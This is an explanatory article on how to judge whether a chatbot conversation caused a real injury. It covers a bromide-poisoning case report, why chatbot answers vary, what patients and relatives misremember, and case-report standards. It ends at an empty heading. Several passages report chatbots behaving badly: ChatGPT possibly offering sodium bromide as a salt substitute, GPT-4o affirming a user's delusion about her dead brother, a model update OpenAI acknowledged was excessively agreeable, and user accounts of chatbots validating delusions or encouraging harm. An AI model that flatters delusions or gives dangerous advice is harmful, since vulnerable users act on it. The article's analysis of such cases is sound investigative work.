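# Evidence standards for attributing a real-world injury to a chatbot conversation

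## What has to be shown, and a poisoning case with no chat record

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever a user writes. People ask them about diet, drugs, symptoms and their own distress, and doctors, relatives and lawyers have described cases in which someone came to harm afterwards. Attribution is the judgement that a particular conversation contributed to a particular injury. Its methods come from medicine, drug safety and the law of toxic substances. The people making this judgement often don't have the transcript, the stored text of both sides of the conversation.

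*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in a medical journal, describes one such case, a poisoning. The medical evidence is about as strong as such evidence gets, but there is very little evidence about the chatbot.

### The bromism case

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric or medical history, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. His vital signs, physical examination, blood sodium, blood alcohol, urine drug screen and a measure of kidney function were all normal.

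His chloride was high, at 126 mmol/L against a normal range of 98 to 108. His anion gap was stranger. Doctors use this figure to check whether the main charged particles in the blood balance. They subtract the chloride and bicarbonate from the sodium, and normally get a small positive number. For this man it was 141 − (126 + 36) = −21. At face value, this meant his blood held far too much negative charge, which suggested that the laboratory had made a measurement error.

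The electrode used in the usual chloride test also responds to bromide, which is chemically similar, so a large amount of bromide in the blood produces a falsely high chloride reading. Aspirin-type drugs and high blood fats can also distort the result, but the man's levels of both were normal. After talking to poison control specialists, his doctors settled on bromism, or bromide poisoning, as the most likely cause. Eichenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that bromism contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide salts. It became rare after the US Food and Drug Administration removed bromide from such products between 1975 and 1989.

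In his first 24 hours in hospital, the man grew more paranoid and began to have visual and auditory hallucinations. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. After he tried to escape, the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. Doctors gave him intravenous fluids, corrected his electrolytes and treated the psychosis with risperidone, up to 3 mg a day. A more specific test eventually measured his bromide at 1700 mg/L, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3 mg/L). Over three weeks, his chloride reading and anion gap returned to normal and the psychosis improved. His doctors tapered the risperidone before he went home, and two weeks later he was still stable without it.

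As he recovered, he told them he had recently noticed acne, small red growths on his skin, fatigue, poor sleep and slight unsteadiness. These symptoms all fitted bromism. He said he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment by eliminating chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced his salt with sodium bromide obtained online.

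Eichenberger and colleagues introduce ChatGPT in part of one sentence. They write that the man made the change after consulting the chatbot, and had read there that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". They had no conversation log and write that "we will never be able to know with certainty" what the output was. They infer from the timeline that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They do not report the date of the conversation, what he asked, whether he told the chatbot that he meant to eat the substitute, or whether he asked once or over many days.

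It is unclear where the remark about cleaning came from. ChatGPT may have written that the swap was for cleaning, in which case the man went ahead despite that context. He may have worked it out later, in hospital, or the doctors may have added it as their guess at what the answer was about. The word "likely" suggests that somebody was guessing. The published account is compatible with ChatGPT having offered bromide as a cleaning chemical or as a seasoning, which would be very different answers.

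### Five links

To attribute an injury to a conversation, an investigator has to establish five things. The bromism case supports them very unevenly.

1. A conversation took place. This is inferred. The man told his doctors about it, and there is no obvious reason to doubt him, but the authors mention no account record and no saved message.
2. The chatbot said the thing alleged. This is unknown. What survives is the doctors' paraphrase of what a patient remembered, after a psychosis, of something he had read more than three months earlier.
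3. The person acted on it. This is inferred. The blood test proves that he took in a great deal of bromide. That he took it as a salt substitute, and because of what he had read on ChatGPT, comes from his own account. The authors mention no container, receipt or order record, any of which would have helped to date the decision.
4. The injury is real. This is documented, by the bromide level, the false chloride reading, the symptoms and the course of the recovery.
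5. The injury would not have happened in that form without the conversation. This is unknown. The plan to give up chloride was the man's own, and nobody can say for certain where he would otherwise have looked for a substitute.

An account can seem plausible at every step and still be a weak basis for attribution, because the doubts about each link compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator is 80% confident of each of the four undocumented links, assuming the earlier ones hold. The confidence in all four together is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which falls short of "more likely than not". Being certain about the injury does not reduce the doubt about the other links.

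### Why the same question can get different answers

One way to fill the gap is to ask ChatGPT again. Eichenberger and colleagues put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, and the answer again included bromide. The strength of this evidence depends on how consistently a chatbot repeats its answers, which may vary for several reasons.

The first is chance. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Even when the software is set to always take the most likely token, the text can change. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for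 the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that. They differed because the load on the server varied. The number of requests the computer processes together alters tiny rounding errors in its arithmetic, which occasionally change which token is most likely.

The same question can also get different answers for other reasons. Companies replace their models: Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, collected answers from GPT-5.4 in April 2026 and found by August that ChatGPT no longer offered the model. Companies also put instructions the user does not see before the user's words, and they do not publish all of them. Earlier messages in the same conversation affect the answer too, so a question about salt may get one answer after a discussion of recipes and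 another after a discussion of swimming pools. Stored memory carries over details from other conversations. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the chatbot used only details saved as memories until April 10, 2025, and has since also drawn on all of a user's past conversations.

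That last change cannot have affected the man with bromism. His case report was published on August 5, 2025, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. He took bromide for three months, spent three weeks in hospital and had a follow-up two weeks later. That adds up to about 18 weeks, so the conversation took place no later than the start of April, even if writing and peer review took no time. The older saved memories could still have affected the conversation.

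Repeated answers to the same question mostly differ little in substance, even when the wording changes. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of questions about computer security, five models each answered 270 prompts ten times. Depending on the model, all ten answers agreed in substance for between 242 and 263 of the prompts, or roughly 90% to 97%. The exceptions included two well-rated answers from one model that contradicted each other on what a secure web connection guarantees. Answers to health questions seem to vary more. Pu and colleagues submitted 50 patients' questions three times each, in fresh sessions with no memory or history, and counted the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to what the patient had already mentioned. On average, two answers to the same question, from the same model by the same route, shared only about 59%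 to 66% of the items that appeared in either.

The two studies measured different things, and a missing item is not a contradiction. But missing items matter in the bromism case, because whether the man received dangerous advice could depend on a single sentence, such as a note that sodium bromide is not for eating, and one run can include such a sentence while the next leaves it out. Repeating the question can show that ChatGPT was capable of mentioning bromide, but it cannot recover the answer he read. Illingworth tried a version of the question on four chatbots in October 2026, and none made the same mistake (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026), but a good answer today does not show that the older model gave him one.

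### Able to cause, and did cause

Courts that hear claims about toxic chemicals distinguish general causation, whether a substance can cause a given kind of injury, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular person. Rodricks (2006) gives the example of a patient who has worked with benzene and has a form of leukaemia. The patient has a compelling case for general causation because benzene is an established cause of that disease. Specific causation depends partly on whether the patient's exposure was large enough.

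The bromism case has two causal steps, one from the conversation to taking the bromide and one from the bromide to the illness, and both questions apply to each step.

There is little difficulty in showing that bromide can cause this kind of illness, or that it did so in this man. Evidence on the general question comes from the old psychiatric admissions and from case reports that European food safety experts collected in *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (2025). Infants given bromide for seizures, for instance, developed skin eruptions and other adverse effects at blood levels of 890 to 1230 mg/L, below this man's 1700 mg/L. On the specific question, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, part of an influential summary of American injury law, describes some diseases as a "signature" of one substance because nothing else produces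 them. Bromism is such a disease by definition. The man also had several vitamin deficiencies and was taking an antipsychotic while he improved, which might leave some doubt about how much of the psychosis was due to bromism. His bromide level and continued stability without the antipsychotic leave little room for that doubt.

Laboratory tests can detect bromide in the blood, but only the patient's history can explain how it got there, so a positive test does not by itself show that ChatGPT was involved. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) describes an 82-year-old man with hallucinations, falls and the same misleading blood results. The source of his bromide was unexplained. In *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Packer lists sources unrelated to chatbots, including some cough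 remedies, Dead Sea salt and some well water.

So the case for blaming the conversation rests on the link between the chatbot and the man's use of bromide. The general question is whether a chatbot's answer can lead people to do something dangerous that they would not otherwise have done, which experiments can test. The specific question is whether it led this man to do so. The Restatement treats exposure as something the injured person must establish in any event, and notes that it is disputed less often with medicines than with workplace chemicals or hazardous waste. Whether someone took a prescribed drug is usually a simple historical fact. In a chatbot case, the exposure is a piece of text, so without the transcript an investigator does not know what the person was exposed to or how much.

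### One cause among several

The chatbot could have contributed to the man's poisoning even though he planned the experiment, obtained the chemical and ate it for three months, because a contributing cause need not be the sole cause. *The causal pie model* retells the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's example of a light in a house, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one of the five is missing, the light does not shine, so each is fully a cause, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the light comes from the switch. In the same way, the man's plan, the online supply of sodium bromide and something he read on ChatGPT could each have been necessary. Attribution requires only that the conversation was one of these necessary causes, and it does not settle who was at fault.

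Testing whether something was a contributing cause means asking what would have happened without it. American courts call this the "but-for" test, and it is the legal version of the fifth link. In the bromism case, there are arguments on both sides.

The man was already set on removing chloride, and he already distilled his own water and kept to an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet. Packer thinks any psychiatrist would want to ask about earlier paranoid tendencies, or about orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with eating purely. He might have reached an odd salt substitute without help. The idea was also available elsewhere. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, recommends the compound for epilepsy, says it tastes very like common salt, and suggests using it in place of salt on bread, butter and eggs.

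But he had searched the literature himself and found only advice about sodium. Few people today would think of bromide as food, and he is unlikely to have come across a note from 1871. The relevant comparison is between the chatbot and whatever he would have tried next, perhaps a search engine, a forum or a chemical supplier's website. Eichenberger and colleagues instead compare it with a medical expert, who they argue would almost certainly not have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. They are surely right about that, but the man gave no sign of planning to consult a doctor. The words "in that form" also matter here, because without ChatGPT he might still have harmed himself in some other way, since his diet had already left him short of vitamins, but he would probably not have had bromism.

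The conversation seems more likely than not to have contributed to the poisoning, provided the man's account of it is roughly accurate. This conclusion depends mostly on his account, which nobody can check.

### A reason to investigate

In drug safety, a signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a particular side effect. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, stresses in *What is a signal?* that a signal is only a hypothesis, with enough data and argument behind it to justify a closer look. If several patients on a new blood-pressure tablet report hearing loss, the regulator has a signal. It does not yet know whether the tablet damaged anyone's hearing, and some of those patients may have been going deaf anyway. An attribution is a claim that the tablet damaged a particular patient's hearing.

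The bromism case is useful as a signal, even though a signal is usually based on more than one report. It gives a doctor who sees an unexplained negative anion gap a reason to ask about salt substitutes and chatbots, and it gives OpenAI a reason to test what its models tell people who want to give up chloride. Neither step requires proof of what ChatGPT wrote to this man, but attributing his poisoning to the chatbot does. Eichenberger and colleagues are mostly careful about this, writing in their discussion that the case highlights how AI can "potentially contribute" to preventable harm. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* (2026), a retelling for general readers, states without qualification that the chatbot suggested he swap one salt for the other.

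## What patients and relatives remember of a conversation

When nobody has the transcript, an investigator has to work from a recall account, which is a description of the conversation from memory. A first-hand account, such as the one the bromism case depends on, comes from the user. A second-hand account comes from a relative or friend, who may have read some or none of the messages.

Even honest patients and relatives make four kinds of mistake when they describe a chatbot conversation. They forget the exact wording, get dates wrong, look for a cause once somebody is ill, and confuse what the chatbot said with what they read elsewhere or came up with themselves. These mistakes weaken the evidence for different links between the conversation and the injury.

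### Lost wording

Psychologists distinguish memory for exact words from memory for gist, the general meaning. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the gist people could recall soon after talking. In a laboratory, 20 groups of three young adults held conversations in pairs. Two people talked for five minutes while the third sat nearby playing computer chess, and they rotated until every pair had talked. All three then watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics. The researchers told them about the memory test only after the video, and gave them ten minutes per conversation to write it down word for word.

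The researchers recorded the conversations and divided the transcripts into ideas of four or five words, about 221 per conversation. People recalled 29.8% of the ideas they had voiced themselves and 22.9% of what their partner had told them. The chess players recalled 12.1% of what they overheard. The scoring was lenient, because any phrase with the same general meaning counted. One participant who had said "Oh damn" got credit for later writing "Oh that's dope". Longer delays seem to make recall worse. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people recalled even less of their partner's side, 12.7% after a week in one and 2.6% after three or four days in the other.

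People's written accounts left out most of the conversation, but what they did recall was mostly right. Excluding comments and inferences, about 95% of the ideas they wrote down matched something in the recording. When people who had taken part in a conversation said who had voiced an idea, they were right about 96% of the time.

The participants were healthy people aged 18 to 25 making small talk. A chatbot user reads the answer, can scroll back to it, and may care about it far more, so the percentages don't apply directly. But the man with bromism was looking back over more than three months and had gone through a psychosis in that time.

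People are especially likely to forget exact wording. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, which estimates memory for wording and memory for gist separately, reports that memory for wording declines as the delay before a test grows. Memory for gist declines too, at least at first. Even a correct gist may not be enough for attribution. Under the laboratory's scoring rule, "bromide can replace chloride" would count as correct whether the chatbot's answer was about cleaning or about food. Forgetting the wording therefore weakens the evidence for the second link, that the chatbot said the thing alleged.

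The problem is particularly awkward when a user says the chatbot gave no warning. Listeners in the experiment failed to recall about 77% of what their partner told them. If the same rate applied here, an investigator who initially put the chance of a warning at 50% would lower it only to about 44% because the user didn't remember one. A warning about poison is more memorable than a remark about ice hockey, so the real drop should be larger, but how much larger is a guess.

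Remembering a warning doesn't prove that there was one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked briefly with a chatbot about a policy issue. Some saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated, and 97.8% of the people who saw only that label remembered it. Another 509 people saw no label, yet 29.5% of them remembered one in a questionnaire afterwards. Nearly everyone had realised they were talking to an AI, so they may have inferred that there was a label. Someone who has seen many chatbot disclaimers could falsely remember one in the same way.

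### Wrong dates and amounts

A wrong date can break the third link by making it look as if the person acted before reading the answer. It can also lead an investigator to examine the wrong version of the model.

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons of what people said about their digital media use with what their devices recorded. The comparisons came from 44 studies and gave a correlation of 0.38, which means the reports account for only about 14% of the variation in the logs. In a separate set of 49 comparisons, the average self-report came within 5% of the average log just three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so an investigator can't correct the error by lowering everyone's estimate.

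People may report more accurately when they are asked sooner. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app tracked social media use on the phones of 495 adolescents. When asked just after the tracked period, they reported an average of 1.63 hours, and the app recorded 1.64 hours. When asked about the past year, they reported 1.44 hours. The close match between the first two averages doesn't show that individuals reported accurately, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

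People also misjudge how they use chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked 52 people to rank the ways they used AI, then analysed 140,834 messages from their chat histories. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Asking the chatbot to make a decision came fourth in the self-reports but first in the histories. Using it to think through a value judgement came second in the self-reports but second to last in the histories. A user who sincerely says "I only used it to think things over" may have been asking it what to do, which matters when judging how far they relied on the answer.

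Some evidence is more encouraging. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compared students' accounts of what they used AI for with their ChatGPT logs. The two were similar except for writing, where students under-reported drafting and editing, perhaps because those are the uses they would least like to admit.

### Looking for a cause

Remembering when a conversation took place is more like remembering when a child's symptoms began than like counting hours. After publicity alleged a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), which later research did not support, parents of autistic children had a reason to think back to the vaccination. *Recall bias, MMR, and autism* (2002) looked at autistic children who had lost skills they had already gained. Parents whose children were diagnosed after the publicity recalled the symptoms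 starting shortly after the vaccine more often than parents of similar children diagnosed earlier.

People who have suffered an injury, or whose child has, have more reason than others to search their memories for causes. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion recall bias, and it may be quite honest. Someone who fell ill in the spring of 2025 and read about the bromism case that August might wrongly place a half-remembered conversation just before the illness, or give it a larger role than a diet forum or a friend who said much the same thing. Either error weakens the evidence for the fifth link, that the injury would not have happened in that form without the conversation. A wrong date also weakens the evidence for the third link.

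Recall bias is a risk, and its size varies. *The Baby Hearts Study* compared what mothers remembered taking in early pregnancy with medical records. The match was slightly worse for mothers of babies with heart defects than for other mothers, but the only statistically significant difference was one on folic acid. The researchers displayed the relevant weeks on an iPad during the questions, which may have helped with dates.

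### Source confusion

People can remember an idea but forget where they got it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 184 adults. Each thought up 40 short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so in some cases it helped with only one of the two. About a week later, the researchers showed people their sentences along with 20 they had never seen, and asked what they had done alone and what they had done with AI.

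People correctly identified the source of an idea 92.4% of the time when they had done everything themselves, and 79.3% of the time when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence. They did much worse when the work was mixed. When the idea was their own and the chatbot had written it up, they were right 64.0% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written it up, they were right only 37.7% of the time, worse than if they had guessed, because they mostly took the chatbot's ideas for their own.

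People's confidence was a poor guide to the accuracy of their memories. They rated their certainty at about 80 out of 100 for both kinds of mixed work, only five points lower than for work they had done alone. They also said they remembered working on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen, and on 39% of those that dealt with a familiar problem.

In many injury cases, a person takes a suggestion from a chatbot and carries it out alone, by buying a product, measuring it out and swallowing it. This resembles the condition in which people most often claimed the chatbot's idea as their own, so source confusion can hide a chatbot's part in an injury as well as exaggerate it. The man with bromism may have made the opposite mistake, crediting ChatGPT with something he had half worked out himself. The plan to give up chloride was his own, and ChatGPT may only have filled in details.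 Still, errors may be rarer in real cases, because a person's own diet is more distinctive than 40 quick ideas about other people's problems.

Zindulka and colleagues offered only two answers, alone or with AI, so their figures don't cover people who mistake a web page for a chatbot. That mistake is easier to make now that search engines show AI-written answers above their results. If the advice came from a web page, the second link fails, and the first may fail too, since there may have been no conversation on the subject.

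### The Human Line Project accounts

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. It collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026, and researchers at King's College London analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began with 237 responses, 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand. Removing blanks, duplicates and responses with too little detail left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Parents, siblings and other close relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand accounts, and partners wrote 27.

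Pairs of clinicians read each account and marked whether it mentioned particular symptoms, outcomes and chatbot behaviour, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 accounts, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102.

To measure how well the raters agreed before the third one stepped in, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck. Two raters who both mark "not mentioned" on nearly every form will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

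kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raters agreed on delusions in 70.8% of the accounts, and kappa was 0.52, which implies chance agreement of roughly 39%. Agreement was 73.5% on whether the chatbot validated the person's beliefs, and kappa was again 0.52. Agreement was 83.8% on whether the chatbot encouraged harm, but kappa was only 0.44, because chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement.

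Morrin and colleagues call the agreement on delusions "only moderate", and suggest that brief accounts written afterwards may not show how firmly someone held a belief. The clinicians rating the accounts agreed more on some plain facts, with a kappa of 1.00 for death by suicide, which four second-hand accounts described, and 0.78 for involuntary admission to hospital. They agreed less on what the chatbot had done. Kappa measures only whether two readers understood an account in the same way, so they could agree completely about an account that was wrong.

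First-hand and second-hand accounts differed a great deal:

| What the account described | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 28.9 |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 13.8 |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | 2.2 |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% | −12.3 |
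| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |

The accounts from users and relatives in the table are not matched descriptions of the same people, so differences between them should not be read as contradictions. Relatives may be more likely to write in about severe or conspicuous cases. The form matters too, because it included a direct question to relatives about whether the person had isolated themselves and listed isolation again among the harms they could tick, but had no question about what the chatbot wrote. That alone might explain why only one relative in 90 described a chatbot encouraging harm, though most relatives had probably not read the conversation, which could also explain it.

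The wording of a question can change what relatives report about things they saw for themselves. *The Emergence of Autism Symptoms Prior to 18 Months of Age*, a literature review, describes a study of young children at high risk of autism. Repeated ratings of the children's behaviour at the time showed that almost 90% of those who turned out to be autistic had lost skills. When researchers later asked the parents whether their child had lost skills, only 30% reported the loss.

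Morrin and colleagues describe their results as "preliminary signal detection", not as evidence of a cause or of how common the harm is. The people who wrote in had chosen to report harm, they described it in retrospect, and nobody had verified their diagnoses. The support group had not designed its form for research, so a symptom missing from an account may still have occurred. The group removed names and contact details before sharing the data, which protected the people who wrote in but meant the researchers could not ask them for a receipt or a screenshot.

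The dates need similar caution. Most of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made one of its models excessively agreeable, but also that chatbot use was growing anyway. The form opened in August, and people's tendency to report recent events could produce much the same cluster.

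### Recall during and after psychosis

Loss of insight means failing to recognise that one's experiences are symptoms of an illness. Morrin and colleagues suggest it may partly explain why users reported it less often than relatives did, since people may not recognise or report their delusions during a delusional episode. It also affects their accounts of the chatbot. Someone who believes a chatbot is sending secret messages may sincerely report such a message after reading an ordinary sentence about the weather. That report is good evidence of how the person understood the text but poor evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

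An account given after recovery has different weaknesses. The person may have slept little during the episode and remember it in fragments, and doctors or relatives may since have given them an explanation for it. They may also play down their own part or leave out the chatbot because they are embarrassed.

A patient's account can still be useful. The man with bromism arrived blaming his neighbour and reporting no supplements, but the account he gave as he recovered fitted his blood test. It makes sense to take an account as soon as the person is well enough and another after recovery, and to keep both with their dates. A detail that appears only in the later account needs an explanation, though details that stay the same may also be wrong. Relatives may know when the person stopped sleeping or started talking about the chatbot, even if they never saw a message.

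### Why testimony is still worth having

Without the man's account, his doctors might never have learned where the bromide came from. Often only the user can say that there was a conversation. In the laboratory, one speaker sometimes remembered what the other had forgotten, but a chatbot user has no human partner to ask.

Testimony is worth taking seriously mainly because much of it can lead to other evidence. An order confirmation for sodium bromide would date the purchase and support the third link, though it would not show why the man bought it. Browser history usually won't contain the chatbot's answer, but it may show visits to a chatbot's website on a given evening, which supports the first link. It may also show the web pages he read that night, which helps with source confusion.

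Messages sent at the time are more valuable still. If someone texted a friend, "ChatGPT says I can use this instead of salt", before any symptoms appeared, a later search for causes could not have shaped the message. The text would still be a paraphrase, but written hours after the conversation rather than months. A friend who remembers being told is weaker evidence, because the friend's memory has the same faults as the user's. Two relatives who have since discussed the illness may have influenced each other's memories, so their accounts are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

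A confirmed detail mainly supports the link it belongs to. A receipt with the right date makes the man's timeline more believable, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot mentioned cleaning.

### Questions for an interviewer

An interviewer who begins with "Did the chatbot tell you to do this?" suggests a cause and a source. It is safer to begin with open questions and write down the answers in the person's own words before anyone looks at any transcript.

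1. "What happened, starting from before you became ill?" The interviewer does not mention a chatbot unless the person does.
2. "Where did you get the idea, and where else did you read or hear about it?" This gives websites, friends and the person's own reasoning an equal chance.
3. "Tell me everything you remember about the conversation, even if it seems unimportant."
4. "What did you type?" The meaning of an answer about salt depends on whether the user mentioned eating it.
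5. "Which words are you sure about, and which are your summary?" The interviewer should record the two separately, and not treat confidence as proof.
6. "What did it say about risks, or about what the advice was for?" A person who remembers nothing on this may still have received a warning.
7. "What else was going on that week?" Birthdays, holidays and paydays help to fix a date. The interviewer can then ask whether the conversation came before or after the purchase.
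8. "What had you already decided before you asked, and what would you have done without an answer?" These questions address the fifth link, although the replies are partly guesswork.
9. "Whom did you tell at the time, and do you still have the messages?"
10. "When did you first think the chatbot had played a part, and what had you read or heard by then?" The answer shows how much room there was for recall bias.
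11. Closed questions come last. Which chatbot was it, on which device and account? Was the person taking drugs or medicines, or sleeping badly?

A relative needs one more question near the start: "What did you see on the screen yourself, and what did the person tell you?"

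## Medical case reports and what chatbot cases supply

A doctor who finds a patient's account unusual may publish a case report, which describes that one patient. The report adds things that a patient's recollection lacks, such as an examination, test results, a diagnosis and some follow-up, so it is usually good evidence that the injury was real. How much it adds about the chatbot conversation depends on what the doctor asked to see. The standard rules for writing case reports don't cover this, because they predate ChatGPT and deal mainly with treatments.

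### What case reports are for

Doctors have long used case reports to warn each other about new diseases and unexpected harms. Riley, Barber and colleagues give two examples in *CARE 2013 Explanations and Elaborations*. A 1961 letter to *The Lancet* described malformations in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, and five reports of a rare pneumonia in 1981 turned out to be early signals of AIDS.

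A case report is weak evidence of cause. The author writes after the event, has no comparison patient, and usually picks the case because it is unusual. Riley and colleagues accept that case reports usually can't exclude a chance association. So many people use chatbots that some will become psychotic soon after a long conversation, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

Journals used to set their own criteria for case reports, and the quality varied, according to *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports*. A group of clinicians, researchers and editors therefore drew up a common checklist. *The CARE guidelines* describes how 27 participants arrived at its 13 items. Six items on the CARE (2013) checklist matter most for attribution:

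- The timeline puts the patient's history and the current illness in order, as a figure or a table.
- The diagnostic assessment covers the tests, the reasoning and the other diagnoses the doctors considered. Riley and colleagues add that authors who are trying to establish cause and effect should document the dose of the exposure and the time from exposure to illness.
- The section on interventions gives the type of treatment, its dose, strength and duration, and any changes with the reasons for them.
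- The follow-up includes later test results, adverse events and whether the patient kept to the treatment, along with how the doctors checked.
- The patient's perspective is a short account of the treatment in the patient's own words.
- Informed consent confirms that the patient agreed to publication.

CARE is mainly a guide for writing case reports. *Methodological quality and synthesis of case series and case reports* (Murad and colleagues, 2018) proposes eight questions for judging them. Three are central to attribution: whether the exposure was adequately ascertained, whether the outcome was adequately ascertained, and whether other causes were ruled out. Three more cover how the patient was selected, whether follow-up was long enough, and whether the report has enough detail for others to use it.

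The last two cover rechallenge (restarting the suspected cause to see whether the problem returns) and whether a larger dose had a larger effect. *Occurrence of Central Nervous System Complications of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Infections*, a review that used the tool, describes these two as specific to reports of adverse drug events. Murad and colleagues suggest using case reports to guide decisions when no higher level of evidence is available, as is often true for chatbot injuries.

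### Conventions written for drugs

Neither CARE nor the Murad tool has an item for a chatbot's name, version, settings or output. Riley and colleagues come closest, remarking that reports of harm should include the product's manufacturer and brand. In a ChatGPT case, those would be "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT". A tablet's brand and strength nearly identify what the patient swallowed, but the name ChatGPT has covered many models, and any one of them can give different answers to the same question.

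The question about exposure can also mislead a reviewer. In the bromism case, the blood test would justify answering "yes", even though nobody established what the chatbot wrote.

Dose is even harder to measure because it depends on what the messages say, which a reviewer can assess only by reading them. Counting hours or messages is not enough, because a thousand messages about homework do not contain more of whatever could cause harm in one message about skipping medication.

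Privacy rules make it harder to establish which version of a chatbot a patient used. Riley and colleagues reproduce a US government list of details to leave out of a case report, which includes dates of admission and discharge, and web addresses. Omitting these is sensible when the exposure is a drug whose formula stays the same for years. Companies change their chatbots much more often, so readers cannot identify the version if a report omits both the date and the model's name.

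### The San Francisco case

In *"You're Not Crazy"*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) had the patient's chat logs, which the doctors in the bromism case lacked. Their patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took 150 mg of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and 40 mg of methylphenidate, a stimulant, every day. She had never been psychotic or manic before. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. She had worked with language models and understood how they function, but had never used a chatbot before.

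According to the case report, she first used a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it about mundane things, but also about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before. She wondered whether he had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot more details about him, pressing it to "unlock" information and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy".

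ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of "digital footprints" from his time online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that could let her build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

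Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised. Her speech was pressured, her thoughts jumped from one subject to the next, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved completely on the third, cariprazine, with clonazepam as needed for sleep. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

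Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, asked it for a form of therapy and had long conversations about a developing relationship. Her account had upgraded automatically to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep because of air travel and again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She was readmitted to hospital, took cariprazine again and left after three days without persistent delusions. She told her doctors that she had long been prone to "magical thinking" and planned to use ChatGPT only for work in future.

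### What the logs settle, and the authors' own doubt

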